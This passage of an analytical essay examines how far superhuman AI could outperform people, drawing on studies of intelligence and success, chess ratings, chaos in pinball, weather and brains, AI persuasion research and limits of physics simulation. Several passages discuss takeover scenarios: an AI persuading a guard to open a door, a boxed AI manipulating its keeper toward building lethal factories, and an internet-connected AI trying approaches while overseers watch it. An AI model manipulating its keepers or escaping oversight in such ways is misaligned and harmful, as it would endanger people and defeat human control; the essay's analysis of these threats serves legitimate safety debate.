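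AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) raises a similar objection. If chief executives need both charisma and intelligence, and few people have a great deal of both, that alone would produce the Swedish figures. The best performance is still hard to reach in an unpredictable environment, because it is difficult to work out which rules of thumb to use. Unpredictability does, however, reduce the marginal benefit of more intelligence. AI Impacts concludes that the gap between people with AI tools and a superintelligent AI may be smaller than one would expect, but that the argument does not show it to be close to zero.

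Chief executives could average only modestly above the mean in intelligence even if each extra unit of intelligence helped as much as the last. Suppose companies rank everybody by overall suitability, which has a correlation of 0.25 with intelligence, and appoint the top one in a thousand. The people they appoint will average 0.84 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, almost exactly what the chief executives of large companies scored. In the same model, someone ten standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, with other qualities drawn at random, would have about a 27% chance of qualifying, compared with 0.1% for people in general. Nobody knows whether the linear relationship continues that far, because no such person has ever lived.

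### Whether the benefit levels off

Another Swedish study, *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023), compared the wages of 59,000 men with their cognitive scores from conscription. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. Differences in prestige among doctors, lawyers, judges, professors and members of parliament were also unrelated to ability, according to Linköping University (2023). The researchers suspected that luck and family background decide who reaches the top, though the University of Amsterdam (2023) warned that the results cover only cognitive skills and only men in Sweden.

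The result does not hold in neighbouring Finland. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) repeated the analysis on Finnish conscripts, using the same ages and a similar test. Below the top tenth of earners, the two countries look almost the same. Within the top tenth, the Finnish scores keep rising, and rise faster nearer the top. Among the top 1% of Finnish earners, 29% had the highest possible score. Terviö called the draft very preliminary and could not explain the difference.

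Both versions of this analysis look at how clever successful people are, but predicting what a cleverer mind would achieve requires looking at how successful clever people become. The results can differ. Most professional basketball players are tall, and those who are not had to be exceptionally good at something else to get in, so height may hardly predict who scores most within the league, even though height helps in basketball. When Terviö compared earnings across levels of ability, they rose with ability at every level, and more steeply at the top. He also cites a study of Finnish patents in which about 7% of the men with the highest scores on a visual reasoning test became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median.

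Long-term studies of exceptionally able children take the right approach, measuring ability first and achievement later. Ordinary tests barely distinguish between children in the top 1%, who all get nearly full marks, even though this group spans about a third of the whole range of ability (Wai, 2014). The best-known project, the American Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, therefore gave a college entrance test to children of about 13. Decades later, those who had scored in the top quarter of the top 1% had more doctorates, patents and scientific publications than those in the bottom quarter. Wai reviewed this kind of evidence and concluded that experts are "born, then made".

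That is good evidence against the idea that intelligence stops mattering once someone is clever enough. It does not refute Barak and Edelman, because a patent or a paper is a short-term product in their sense. A high early score may also have given these children access to better schools and teachers, which would have helped them even if their extra ability did not.

### What experts learn from

Intelligence might help more in jobs where people find out whether they were right. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, reviewed psychologists' research on expertise with superhuman AI in mind. Experts develop mental representations, which are stored patterns they use to recognize what matters in a situation and predict what is likely to happen next. To develop good ones, they need practice, quick and clear feedback, and a field with stable regularities.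 Weather forecasters, chess masters and test pilots have these conditions and become very good. Stock brokers, psychiatrists and intelligence analysts often do not, and long experience helps them much less.

Some of this experience supports the sceptics. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein judged that long-term political forecasting offers practically no regularities to learn, and in a large study by Philip Tetlock, experts did no better at it than attentive newspaper readers. An AI that cannot find out whether its ten-year strategy worked has the same difficulty as a person.

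Tetlock's later forecasting tournament gives the other side some support. Volunteers forecast events some months away, such as whether Greece would stay in the European Union, and were scored from 0 (perfect) to 2, with 0.5 for random guessing. After the first year, the best forecasters, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, had a score of 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the other participants. That comparison overstates their advantage, since they were selected for doing well that year. But their score improved to 0.07 in the second year, and their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than other people's at 100 days. They also beat professional analysts who had access to secret information, though most superforecasters weren't specialists in the subjects they were asked about.

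So even where prediction is hard, ordinary educated people did much less well than is possible. Sotala thinks an AI could do better still. According to Klein, people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, probably because working memory holds no more, whereas a computer model can handle thousands of variables. Sotala adds that a field can become more predictable as people acquire better theories and instruments, as weather forecasting did. But the superforecasters did not win by considering vastly more factors than everyone else, and a model with thousands of variables is limited by what its builder knows about each of them. The tournament shows room for improvement in forecasts months ahead, but it did not test forecasts decades ahead, which are the ones that worry Barak and Edelman.

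### More computing, better chess

Chess gives a cleaner measurement, because computers have played it at every level from beginner to far beyond the best human. Players have Elo ratings, calculated from their wins and losses. A player rated 100 above an opponent can expect to score about 64% of the points in their games.

A 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP) plotted the ratings of the best chess programs over more than thirty years. The ratings rose in almost a straight line, while computing power grew exponentially and the algorithms improved at a similar pace. Each further gain in rating therefore took more computation than the last. The post used this as evidence against runaway self-improvement. If designing better machines is like chess, so that the rate of progress grows only with the logarithm of the designer's intelligence, then intelligence grows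 roughly in proportion to T log T over time T, which is only slightly faster than a straight line.

Whether returns diminish in chess depends on the unit, however. An extra 100 Elo points multiplies the ratio of game points won to game points lost by about 1.8, whatever the starting level, and an extra 400 multiplies it by ten. Steady gains in Elo therefore mean exponential growth in the odds of winning. Neither unit is always the right one. Someone who wants to beat a particular opponent cares about the odds, but someone who already wins 99 games in 100 gains almost nothing from improving them.

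The straight line also continued past the human range. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, gives the highest human rating as 2882, Magnus Carlsen's, and puts the best programs above 3600. The comparison is approximate because engines and people mostly play in separate pools, but taken at face value, a gap of 718 points would give Carlsen an expected score of less than two out of a hundred games. Programs pulled this far ahead despite slow returns to computation because the computation kept growing.

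### Apes, and the limits of human evidence

People who expect a lot from superhuman AI think all these comparisons are too narrow. The difference between an average person and a brilliant one is tiny next to the difference between a person and a chimpanzee. Charm, persuasion and political skill, which help people run companies, come from the brain too. The human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Sotala cites, infers from this that large gains in ability do not always need exponentially more hardware.

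Barak and Edelman instead think people's main advantage over chimpanzees is that they pass on what they learn. The brains that produced modern science are no better than those of hunter-gatherers, and Newton got further than Archimedes because he was born later and had more to build on. They also suggest that humans have crossed a threshold like the one in computing, where any machine above a certain level of complexity can run any program, given enough time and memory. Beyond it, total resources matter more than the power of any one brain or machine.

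The threshold argument leaves out how long the thinking takes. A person with a pencil could in principle carry out every step of a modern chess program, but would not finish the first move in a lifetime. The argument about culture is stronger, though it may support the other side more. If humans became powerful by sharing knowledge, a system that can copy everything it has learned into a million others has much more of that advantage, because human teaching takes years and much is lost along the way.

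Human evidence is weakest on copying and speed. No company can copy an exceptional engineer, so studies of exceptional people cannot show what ten thousand copies of one would do together, each working many times faster than the original. Sceptics answer that the world's eight billion people are already general intelligences, and that if intelligence were the scarce input, we would not expect many of them to be underemployed and available for a few dollars an hour. But most of those people have not trained as biologists or engineers, and training them would take years, whereas an AI has to be trained only once and can then be copied.

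Intelligence and power are only weakly linked among people, and sceptics assume this would remain true far beyond the human range. Optimists assume that a jump like the one from chimpanzee to human can happen again, but their only example is one in which brains, language and culture all changed together. Human experience is more useful for narrower predictions. It gives good reason to expect superhuman AI to do very well at work with quick feedback and a clear standard of success, but much less reason to be confident, either way, about how it would do with strategies that take decades to judge.

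## Systems that cannot be predicted far ahead

Strategies that take decades to judge are hard partly because many unforeseen things can happen in the meantime. Barak and Edelman assumed this unpredictability. For some systems, however, one can calculate how far ahead prediction is possible, and that limit applies to any mind, however intelligent.

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant. He wrote that it would see the future as clearly as the past. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that no real superintelligence could come close to this. They assume it has unlimited thinking power and memory but must obey the laws of physics, so it cannot measure anything perfectly, and in some systems a tiny measurement error soon ruins the prediction.

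### How quickly uncertainty grows

A *chaotic system* is one in which small uncertainties grow exponentially, so that detailed prediction fails after a limited time. If an observer starts with an uncertainty of δ₀, the uncertainty after a time t is roughly

δ(t) = δ₀ × e^(t/τ)

The constant τ is the *Lyapunov time*, the time in which the uncertainty grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. A prediction becomes useless once the uncertainty reaches some size Δ, such as the width of a storm. Setting δ(t) equal to Δ and solving for t gives the furthest time one can predict:

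T = τ × ln(Δ/δ₀)

Measuring the starting state k times more precisely adds τ × ln k to this horizon. Each thousandfold improvement adds about 6.9 Lyapunov times. If the starting uncertainty is a thousandth of Δ, doubling the horizon takes measurements a thousand times more precise, and doubling it again takes a further millionfold improvement. Heninger and Johnson describe this as logarithmic returns to better measurement.

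Greater intelligence would extend the prediction horizon mainly by reducing the initial error, δ₀. A better mind can correct a faulty theory, avoid rounding errors and design finer instruments, but it cannot remove the random motion of atoms or quantum uncertainty. The horizon also grows only logarithmically as δ₀ shrinks, so each tenfold reduction in δ₀ adds the same amount of time.

The formula is of little use without a value for τ. AI Impacts, a research group that published Heninger and Johnson's essay, thinks the slow churning of rock in the Earth's mantle may be chaotic, but with a Lyapunov time of at least 100,000 years. Chaos that slow does not prevent any predictions people care about.

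### Tic-tac-toe, chess and pinball

AI Impacts compares three games to show that the room to improve on human play varies. Tic-tac-toe leaves none, because it is so easy that almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw. Chess leaves plenty, and computers have been ahead of the best humans since 1997. The group argues that pinball also leaves little room, because planning a shot is so hard that no mind can do it well once the ball has bounced more than a few times.

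Heninger (2023) worked out the pinball case for a simplified table, flat and without friction, on which a ball bounces between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is 5 cm. If two launches differ sideways by a tiny distance d, the balls strike the curved edge of a disk at points where the surface faces in directions that differ by an angle of at least d/R. Reflection doubles that difference to at least 2d/R, so the balls are at least 2dL/R apart when they reach the next disk. With these measurements 2L/R is 5, so the uncertainty grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

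If two balls start an atom's width apart, the gap between them is about 10⁻¹⁰ m. Each bounce multiplies it by 5, so after 12 bounces it has grown about 244 million times, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the centre of a disk, the other misses it. Aiming more finely than an atom's width wouldn't help much, because quantum mechanics would then make the ball's speed less certain.

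| Uncertainty at launch | Bounces until it reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| Width of an atom (0.1 nanometres) | 11.9 |

Each thousandfold improvement in measurement precision lets an observer predict about four more bounces. The maximum number of predictable bounces is low, but it is still about six times what someone could predict by measuring only to the nearest millimetre.

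The limit on how far ahead anyone can predict a pinball among the disks does not limit a player's score. Heninger concludes that a player who cannot predict the ball cannot plan a strategy that works consistently, but his own post contains a counterexample. According to AI Impacts, professional players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, and repeat the shot, which keeps the ball away from the chaotic parts of the board.

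Critics also object that if chaos is everywhere and planning requires prediction, then humans cannot plan either, yet they build dams and run airlines. To argue that chaos limits superhuman AI in particular, a sceptic must also claim that people have already found most of the regularities worth exploiting. Nobody has shown this in general, but researchers can examine it in weather forecasting, where generations of specialists had worked on the problem before AI models arrived.

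### The weather two weeks from now

Meteorologists have long held that nobody can forecast a particular day's weather more than about two weeks ahead. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains that this limit is stricter than ordinary chaos would impose. In the pinball example, a better measurement always lets us predict a few more bounces, at least until quantum mechanics intervenes. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that in the atmosphere, better measurements eventually stop extending the forecast.

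Errors in the position and strength of large storms double about every three days. Errors in single clouds double faster, and errors in the small swirls inside clouds double faster still. Suppose that a computer model divides the atmosphere into boxes and forecasts storms well for seven days. Halving the size of the boxes lets the model represent finer detail, but errors in that finer detail grow twice as fast, so the improvement adds only half as much time, 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days. Continuing for ever gives

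7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

In what Palmer calls the real butterfly effect, any nonzero initial error, however small, makes the forecast fail after a fixed time. No one knows whether the equations of fluid motion strictly have this property. Palmer says the question is related to the Navier-Stokes problem, and OpenAI has since announced a solution to that problem.

AI models have improved weather forecasts but have not extended their range far. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing AI forecasts alongside its physics-based ones in 2025. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the AI's errors are 5 to 15% smaller for most variables out to 15 days, and its rain forecasts stay as accurate for up to a day longer. The AI also predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones better, though it tends to underestimate their strength.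 According to undated ECMWF slides, the best AI systems generally extend the range of forecasts by about half a day.

A gain of that size fits the logarithmic relationship. If errors double every three days, a forecast with errors 5 to 15% smaller should stay useful for 0.2 to 0.7 days longer. This check is rough because real errors grow more slowly as they approach their maximum.

AI weather models run tens of thousands of times faster than physics-based ones, but they are poorly suited to finding the limit of prediction because they do not properly reproduce the butterfly effect, the process thought to cause it. In *Can AI‐based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect*, Selz and Craig (2026) tested several leading models and found that none simulated the effect in a physically consistent way. In some, very small errors grew no faster than larger ones, and there was no sign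 of a fundamental limit. Others showed both the faster growth and a limit, but only because of numerical noise in the computation. Selz and Craig note that in physics-based simulations, tiny disturbances affect even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks.

Newer models that generate many possible forecasts at once do somewhat better. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) used four of these models to make 50 forecasts each, all starting from the same day in June 2021. Errors in all four spread from small scales to larger ones, as they should, but the models did poorly at reproducing the rapid early growth of the smallest errors. The lack of a two-week limit in an AI model is therefore poor evidence that the atmosphere has no such limit.

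The models may even forecast so well because they are insensitive to small-scale errors. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained twelve neural networks of identical design on a toy atmosphere. Its 8 slow variables stand for large weather patterns and its 256 fast ones for small-scale turbulence. Six of the networks predicted the future and six reconstructed the past. The six forecasting networks differed only in how much detail they were given. One that was given every variable at every time step showed something like the butterfly effect, and its forecasts of the large patterns were about seven times worse than those of a network given only the slow variables at longer intervals. The network with less data had learned the average effect of the turbulence without learning to magnify its own small errors.

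The same thing happens in a real forecasting system, the 2023 AI model Pangu-Weather, which has versions that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that the 24-hour version gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The 1-hour version comes closest to reproducing the butterfly effect, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days.

Their paper also describes a past mistake about what is impossible. Before these models existed, one estimate held that forecasting weather from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. Today's models learn from about 40 years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day that closely resembled the present one. Neural networks use a different method, so the limit didn't apply to them.

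The two-week limit may have the same weakness. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, took 732 forecasts from 2020 by the AI model GraphCast and adjusted the starting conditions of each until the forecast matched the weather that followed. The adjustments were about as small as the usual errors in measuring the atmosphere, but they cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. A subset of 61 forecasts with longer adjustment remained useful for 27.5 days and kept some skill for 33.

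Vonich and Hakim infer that small-scale errors may affect large weather patterns only weakly, and that the atmosphere is predictable for at least a month. But they found the right starting conditions by looking at the later weather, which no forecaster can do. Some of their adjustments to the starting conditions also corrected faults in GraphCast rather than in the measurements. When they fed the same starting conditions into Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. To extend the adjustments beyond two weeks, they had to use more precise arithmetic because longer forecasts needed ever finer changes at the start, as expected in a chaotic system whatever its exact limit.

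The limit on weather forecasting may be a month rather than the two weeks given in textbooks, but nobody knows how to forecast that far ahead. If the limit is a month, a superhuman forecaster would be valuable to farmers and shipping companies but still could not predict the weather on a given day next year.

Weather forecasters can still provide useful probabilities near the limit of prediction. They run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points and report how many contain a storm. Palmer describes relief agencies that send food and medicine before a disaster happens, once its probability passes a threshold they set in advance. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable when the details are not, but they add that in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably.

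### Chaos in the brain

Some argue that if people's brains are chaotic, a superintelligence could not predict what a particular person will do, and would find it harder to manipulate them. This argument matters most to people who fear an AI that could persuade anyone to do anything.

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects evidence for chaos, from single cells up. In connected nerve cells from guinea pigs, uncertainty doubles in about 5 to 10 milliseconds. When a light flashes more than 15 times a second, the retina's response becomes chaotic. During an epileptic seizure, the electrical activity of the whole brain is clearly chaotic, with uncertainty doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At that rate, recording the brain a thousand times more precisely would extend a prediction by three to five seconds.

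The evidence for chaos in a healthy brain is weaker. Researchers disagree about whether normal scalp recordings show chaos or some kind of noise, and RIKEN (2024), a Japanese research institute, described the question as still under debate.

Chaos may also limit how well a superintelligence could manipulate people. It might copy someone's brain into a computer, try thousands of sentences on the copy and then say the one that worked. Even if it could run such a simulation, the copy would soon stop behaving like the original if the brain is chaotic in the relevant way. AI Impacts thinks this would happen within about a second. The best way to predict a person's behaviour may then be the rules of thumb and empathy that people already use, which could put a fairly low limit on how persuasive an AI can be.

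The weak step in the argument is from unpredictable nerve cells to unpredictable behaviour. A prediction that someone will go to work tomorrow does not depend on which cells fire at breakfast. Two RIKEN researchers built a model network that received information about an object's location. Its chaotic activity made individual cells fire irregularly from moment to moment, but their average firing over time was still informative. Real brains may do something similar. Wang's *A week in the life of the human brain* analysed 3 to 12 days of recordings from electrodes inside the heads of twenty people. Their brain networks settled into stable states that predicted behaviour, and bursts of chaotic activity accompanied changes from one behaviour to another.

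AI Impacts accepts that some human behaviour is predictable long in advance, and claims only that some aspects are not. But someone who wants to manipulate people can choose which aspects to work on, so unpredictability protects people only when the manipulation depends on an unpredictable aspect.

### Life outcomes and world events

Researchers can test how well people's lives can be predicted without settling what happens in the brain. The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The organisers had data on more than 4,000 American families from a child's birth to age nine, with nearly 13,000 variables. They asked 160 teams to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether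 the family had been evicted.

The teams' best models explained only about 20% of the differences between families in grades and hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. A simple statistical model using four variables chosen by a specialist did almost as well. The teams' errors depended much more on which family they were predicting than on which method they used.

The best machine learning barely beat the simple model. It should have done much better if better methods were all that was missing, so this is good evidence that a lack of intelligence was not what limited predictions from those files. It is much weaker evidence of chaos, because the surveys may have left out things that mattered, such as a supportive teacher. An AI that could talk to the families every week would know more than the teams did. A few thousand families may also be too few to reveal complicated patterns.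 The challenge shows roughly how well outcomes can be predicted six years ahead from one particular set of data, but not how far better data would improve the predictions.

Forecasting world events is a fairer test of AI, because forecasters can read whatever they like. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute used its ForecastBench test to compare AI models with superforecasters, the exceptionally accurate human forecasters whom Tetlock identified. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model 0.101. The models were already more accurate than the general public, and the institute's straight-line projection was that they would match the superforecasters in late 2026. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so the gap may already have closed.

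However, matching the best humans would not show where the limit on forecasting accuracy lies. Chess programs matched the world champion and then became far stronger. If AI forecasters stall at about the superforecasters' score while they keep improving at mathematics and programming, that will suggest that world events cannot be predicted much more accurately. If their scores keep falling (lower is better), the superforecasters were also well short of the limit. Questions that resolve within months can be used to test this fairly soon, but only for forecasts of that range.

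### Whether persuasion needs prediction

AI Impacts suggested checking its claim about manipulation by looking at how far the most effective human persuaders can go. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from June 2026, provided a more direct check. Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

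These results are evidence against the idea that expert humans are close to the limit of persuasion, but they don't show that AI can predict what one person will think next. An earlier study by the same lead author, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), suggests how AI could persuade people without such predictions. It tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. Training the models to persuade made a much larger difference. The most persuasive models filled their answers with facts and claims, though these were also less often accurate.

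A persuader can therefore do well by knowing what works on average. Suppose a fundraiser approaches 10,000 people, who decide independently, and a better appeal raises each person's chance of donating from 10% to 13%. The number of donors will rise from about 1,000 to about 1,300, give or take a few dozen. Nobody can predict which people will donate, but the fundraiser doesn't need to know, because the unpredictability of individuals mostly cancels out in a large group, as it does for an insurance company.

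Averages don't help an AI whose plan depends on one person, such as a particular guard who must open a particular door. A threefold advantage in raising donations is little evidence that the AI could persuade that guard. Heninger and Johnson's claim was about precise, long-term control over an individual, which neither study tested. Even so, the AI would not need to know at the start of a conversation what the guard will say in an hour, because it could hear each reply and change course.

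### Steering instead of forecasting

The most general reply to the argument from chaos is that a controller can change course. It measures the system repeatedly and corrects small errors before they grow, whereas a forecaster measures once and then waits.

If a camera can locate a pinball to within a hundredth of a millimetre but measures it only once, the uncertainty in its position reaches 2 cm after about five bounces. If the camera instead measures the ball between every two bounces, and a device nudges it slightly each time, the uncertainty grows only to a twentieth of a millimetre before the next measurement and correction. The ball can then keep bouncing between the disks indefinitely, although the controller never predicts more than a bounce or two ahead.

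Engineers already control some systems they cannot predict far ahead by acting on them quickly. The hot plasma in an experimental fusion reactor is turbulent, and fast magnetic controls help to hold it in place without anyone forecasting its detailed motion. Sometimes control does not even require measurement. A rigid pendulum will balance upside down if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough.

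To control a chaotic system, according to AI Impacts, a controller must be able to push on it in the same way as the disturbances do, and must act faster than the Lyapunov time. Controlling every detail of a chaotic brain would require microscopic adjustments inside the skull more than once a second. AI Impacts concludes that nobody could completely control a human brain, which is surely right, but few plans require complete control. For example, an employer who wants someone to turn up every morning needs to influence only one decision a day, and can usually do so by paying a salary.

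Feedback also takes time. A controller has to wait for events to happen before it can learn from them, so it cannot finish a ten-year strategy early by thinking faster. It can still avoid more of the mistakes along the way, which may be very valuable.

Stories about dangerous AI differ in how much prediction they require. In one that AI Impacts describes, an AI locked in a box says something to its keeper that slightly changes the keeper's tone in the next conversation. This starts a long chain of events that ends in the construction of factories that can kill everyone. Chaos makes this story ridiculous, because the AI would have to foresee every step with no chance to correct course. Chaos is much less of an obstacle to an AI with an internet connection that tries ten approaches and drops the ones that fail. People who want to stop such an AI can also watch what it does and respond. They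 would gain more from cutting off its information and its means of acting than from trusting that events are too unpredictable for it to plan.

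## Simulation and the real world

Chaotic systems are hard to predict far ahead because nobody can measure their starting state perfectly. A grain of salt does not have this problem because its atoms stay in place, and physicists have known the equation that governs its electrons since the 1920s. If calculation can replace experiment anywhere, it should do so here. An AI that could calculate how any material or molecule behaves would need far less of the laboratory work and years of waiting that sceptics point to.

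Sceptics have three reasons for doubting that simulation will go that far. An exact calculation may need more computing power than anyone will ever have. An approximation small enough to run may give the wrong answer. And a model trained on simulations may fail in the real world because of something the simulator left out. All three problems can contribute to the *simulation gap*, the difference between what a computer model predicts and what the real system does. More computing power helps when an exact calculation is too large, and better theory helps when the approximation is wrong, but neither helps when the simulator lacks a fact about the real system.

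### The cost of an exact answer

A computational physicist who doubts the wilder stories about AI proposed a test case, which is to calculate a material's *band gap* to within 1%. The material's structure and chemical make-up are known, but nobody has studied it. A band gap is a range of energies that the electrons in a material cannot have. Its width determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs, and transistors also depend on it.

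In principle this means solving one equation, Schrödinger's. The trouble is that electrons influence one another, so a computer can't deal with them one at a time. It has to store a wavefunction, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons at once. If the computer divides each direction in space into K points, one electron has K³ possible positions and N electrons have K³ᴺ possible arrangements. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. On a coarse grid of ten points in each direction, the wavefunction takes

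10^(3 × 28) = 10⁸⁴ numbers

That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and it is only what the computer needs to store the problem before it starts solving it. Electrons are interchangeable, so many of these numbers are duplicates, but removing them still leaves about 10⁵⁴.

Better hardware helps little, because each extra electron multiplies the storage needed by a thousand. A computer with a billion times as much memory could handle only three more electrons. A superhuman AI using the same method would need the same memory.

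### Two cheaper methods

Physicists therefore solve easier equations. The most popular approach, density functional theory (DFT), replaces the wavefunction with the density of electrons at each point in space. For salt, that means a function of three coordinates instead of 84. DFT would be exact if physicists knew the exact form of one term, the exchange-correlation functional, which covers the subtler ways electrons affect one another. Nobody knows it, so they have to approximate it.

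The simplest approximation is the local density approximation (LDA), which treats the electrons around each point as part of a uniform electron gas. A more elaborate method, GW, usually starts from a DFT result and corrects the energy needed to add or remove an electron by calculating how the other electrons partly screen its charge.

The running time of LDA grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons, and the running time of GW roughly as the fourth power. The physicist assumed that LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core machine and, for simplicity, that the two methods differ only in how their running times grow.

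| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

On a computer a thousand times faster, LDA could handle ten times as many electrons in the same time, and GW 5.6 times as many. This is a great improvement on three electrons per billionfold, but it still puts large systems out of reach of the better method. (Pure crystals are small problems, because the same few atoms repeat for ever. The large numbers matter for surfaces, impurities and big molecules.)

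Even small crystals can require too much computing power to simulate. *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (Großmann, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) tried several versions of GW on 171 materials with at most six atoms in the repeating unit. The most complete version finished for 101 of them. Most of the failures came from a lack of memory or computing time, although the project used several million processor-hours.

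### How wrong the answers are

The physicist took the errors from *Quasiparticle Self-Consistent GW Theory*, a 2006 paper by van Schilfgaarde, Kotani and Faleev that compares calculated band gaps with measured ones. Gallium arsenide, a common semiconductor, has a measured gap of 1.52 electronvolts (eV, a unit of energy). LDA gives 0.21 eV, and a single round of GW gives 1.29 eV. The paper's version of GW repeats the calculation until the result no longer depends on the starting guess, and gives 1.77 eV, which is 16% too high.

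The paper described its errors as small and highly systematic, which they were by the standards of the time. But by the physicist's reading of its chart, the method was still off by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. No existing method could guarantee 1% accuracy for every material, however long it ran.

Großmann and colleagues have since tested the methods on a wider range of materials. Their results for the 94 materials on which every method finished are less kind to the 2006 version:

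| Method | Average error (eV) |
|---|---|
| HSE06, a costlier form of DFT | 0.82 |
| Repeated GW, the 2006 version | 0.60 |
| mBJ, a cheaper form of DFT | 0.58 |
| One round of GW, with a fuller treatment of screening | 0.31 |
| Repeated GW, with a correction for electrons and the gaps they leave behind | 0.30 |

For a material with a band gap of 2 eV, 1% accuracy means an error of 0.02 eV, one fifteenth of the lowest average error in the table.

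Some of the accuracy is also luck. For diamond, the best method gives a band gap of 5.64 eV, close to the measured 5.5. But the calculation holds the atoms still, and real atoms vibrate even at absolute zero, which narrows diamond's gap by about 0.4 eV. The result is nearly right because another approximation happens to make the calculated gap too small, and the two errors nearly cancel. In copper chloride, vibrations matter little, so nothing cancels the second error. The most complete method gives 2.84 eV against a measured 3.4, and the simpler 2006 version gets closer, with 3.64. A good average on known materials is therefore an uncertain guide to a new one, where the errors may not cancel.

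### Perfect crystals and real ones

The 1% requirement is stricter than it sounds, because published measurements often disagree by more than that. *A data-driven approach for systematic correction of electronic bandgaps* (Carvalho, Marif and colleagues, 2026) collected measured bandgaps for 752 materials. For the 249 with more than one published value, the highest and lowest typically differed by 0.20 eV.

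In a few cases the calculation appears to be right and the measurement wrong. For barium oxide, Großmann and colleagues calculated a gap of 4.07 eV, while the experiment in their reference data had reported 4.8 eV. They found two older experiments with values of about 4.0 to 4.1 eV, and signs that the sample used in the newer experiment had reacted with carbon dioxide at its surface. For beryllium selenide, they calculated 3.98 eV, against a reported 5.5 eV. A later X-ray experiment found 3.8 eV, and the earlier one had probably measured a different, larger energy step in the same material. A good simulation can reveal a mistaken measurement, although in both cases other experiments were needed to support the calculation.

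For copper sulphide, by contrast, the calculation finds no band gap in a perfect crystal, but measurements give 1.1 to 1.2 eV. Real copper sulphide is highly disordered and does not contain exactly two copper atoms for every sulphur atom, so even an exact solution of Schrödinger's equation for the perfect crystal would describe the wrong material. The same applies to any particular piece of silicon, because its gap depends on its impurities, temperature and pressure. Somebody has to measure those, or make the silicon so carefully that they hardly vary, which is roughly what the chip industry does.

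### Answers that are good enough

The writer Ramez Naam used chemistry and protein folding to illustrate the argument from steeply rising difficulty. Gwern, answering Naam and others, first objects that proofs of hardness usually concern the exact answer to the worst possible case.

The travelling salesman problem, the standard example of a hard computation, asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. Nobody knows a method that is fast for every map. Yet people have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly, and by 2007 they had a route through 1.9 million places that was within 0.05% of the shortest. They exploited regularities in the maps they had and, in the larger case, accepted a route slightly longer than the best. Gwern adds that a solver can often change the problem. A warehouse robot that navigates badly can work well once somebody paints lines on the floor. Chemists might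 also change the machine, since a quantum computer with a few hundred working qubits, its basic units of memory, might simulate molecules that ordinary computers can't.

This is a good answer to the figure of 10⁸⁴, because engineers made LEDs without the full wavefunction. It is a weaker answer to the errors in the approximations. Anyone can check a proposed route by adding up its length and comparing it with a proven minimum, but nobody knows whether a predicted band gap is off by 0.05 eV or 1 eV until someone makes the material or runs a much better calculation.

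How much a simulation's errors matter depends on what the prediction is for. Physicists already use rough simulations to screen thousands of candidate materials, most of which nobody has ever made. A quick calculation rules out 90% of them, a more demanding one narrows down the rest, and a laboratory makes the few that remain. Losing some good candidates is acceptable in this kind of screening, but the same errors would ruin a secret plan in which every step had to work the first time.

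The physicist also argued that there is a hard mathematical limit to the accuracy anyone can reach in a given time. That must be true, but nobody has worked out where the limit lies for band gaps. GW's record shows what human theorists have managed so far. One reader doubted that physicists left alone for another century would still be using GW. If they would find something better by then, a faster and cleverer theorist might find it sooner.

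### AlphaFold

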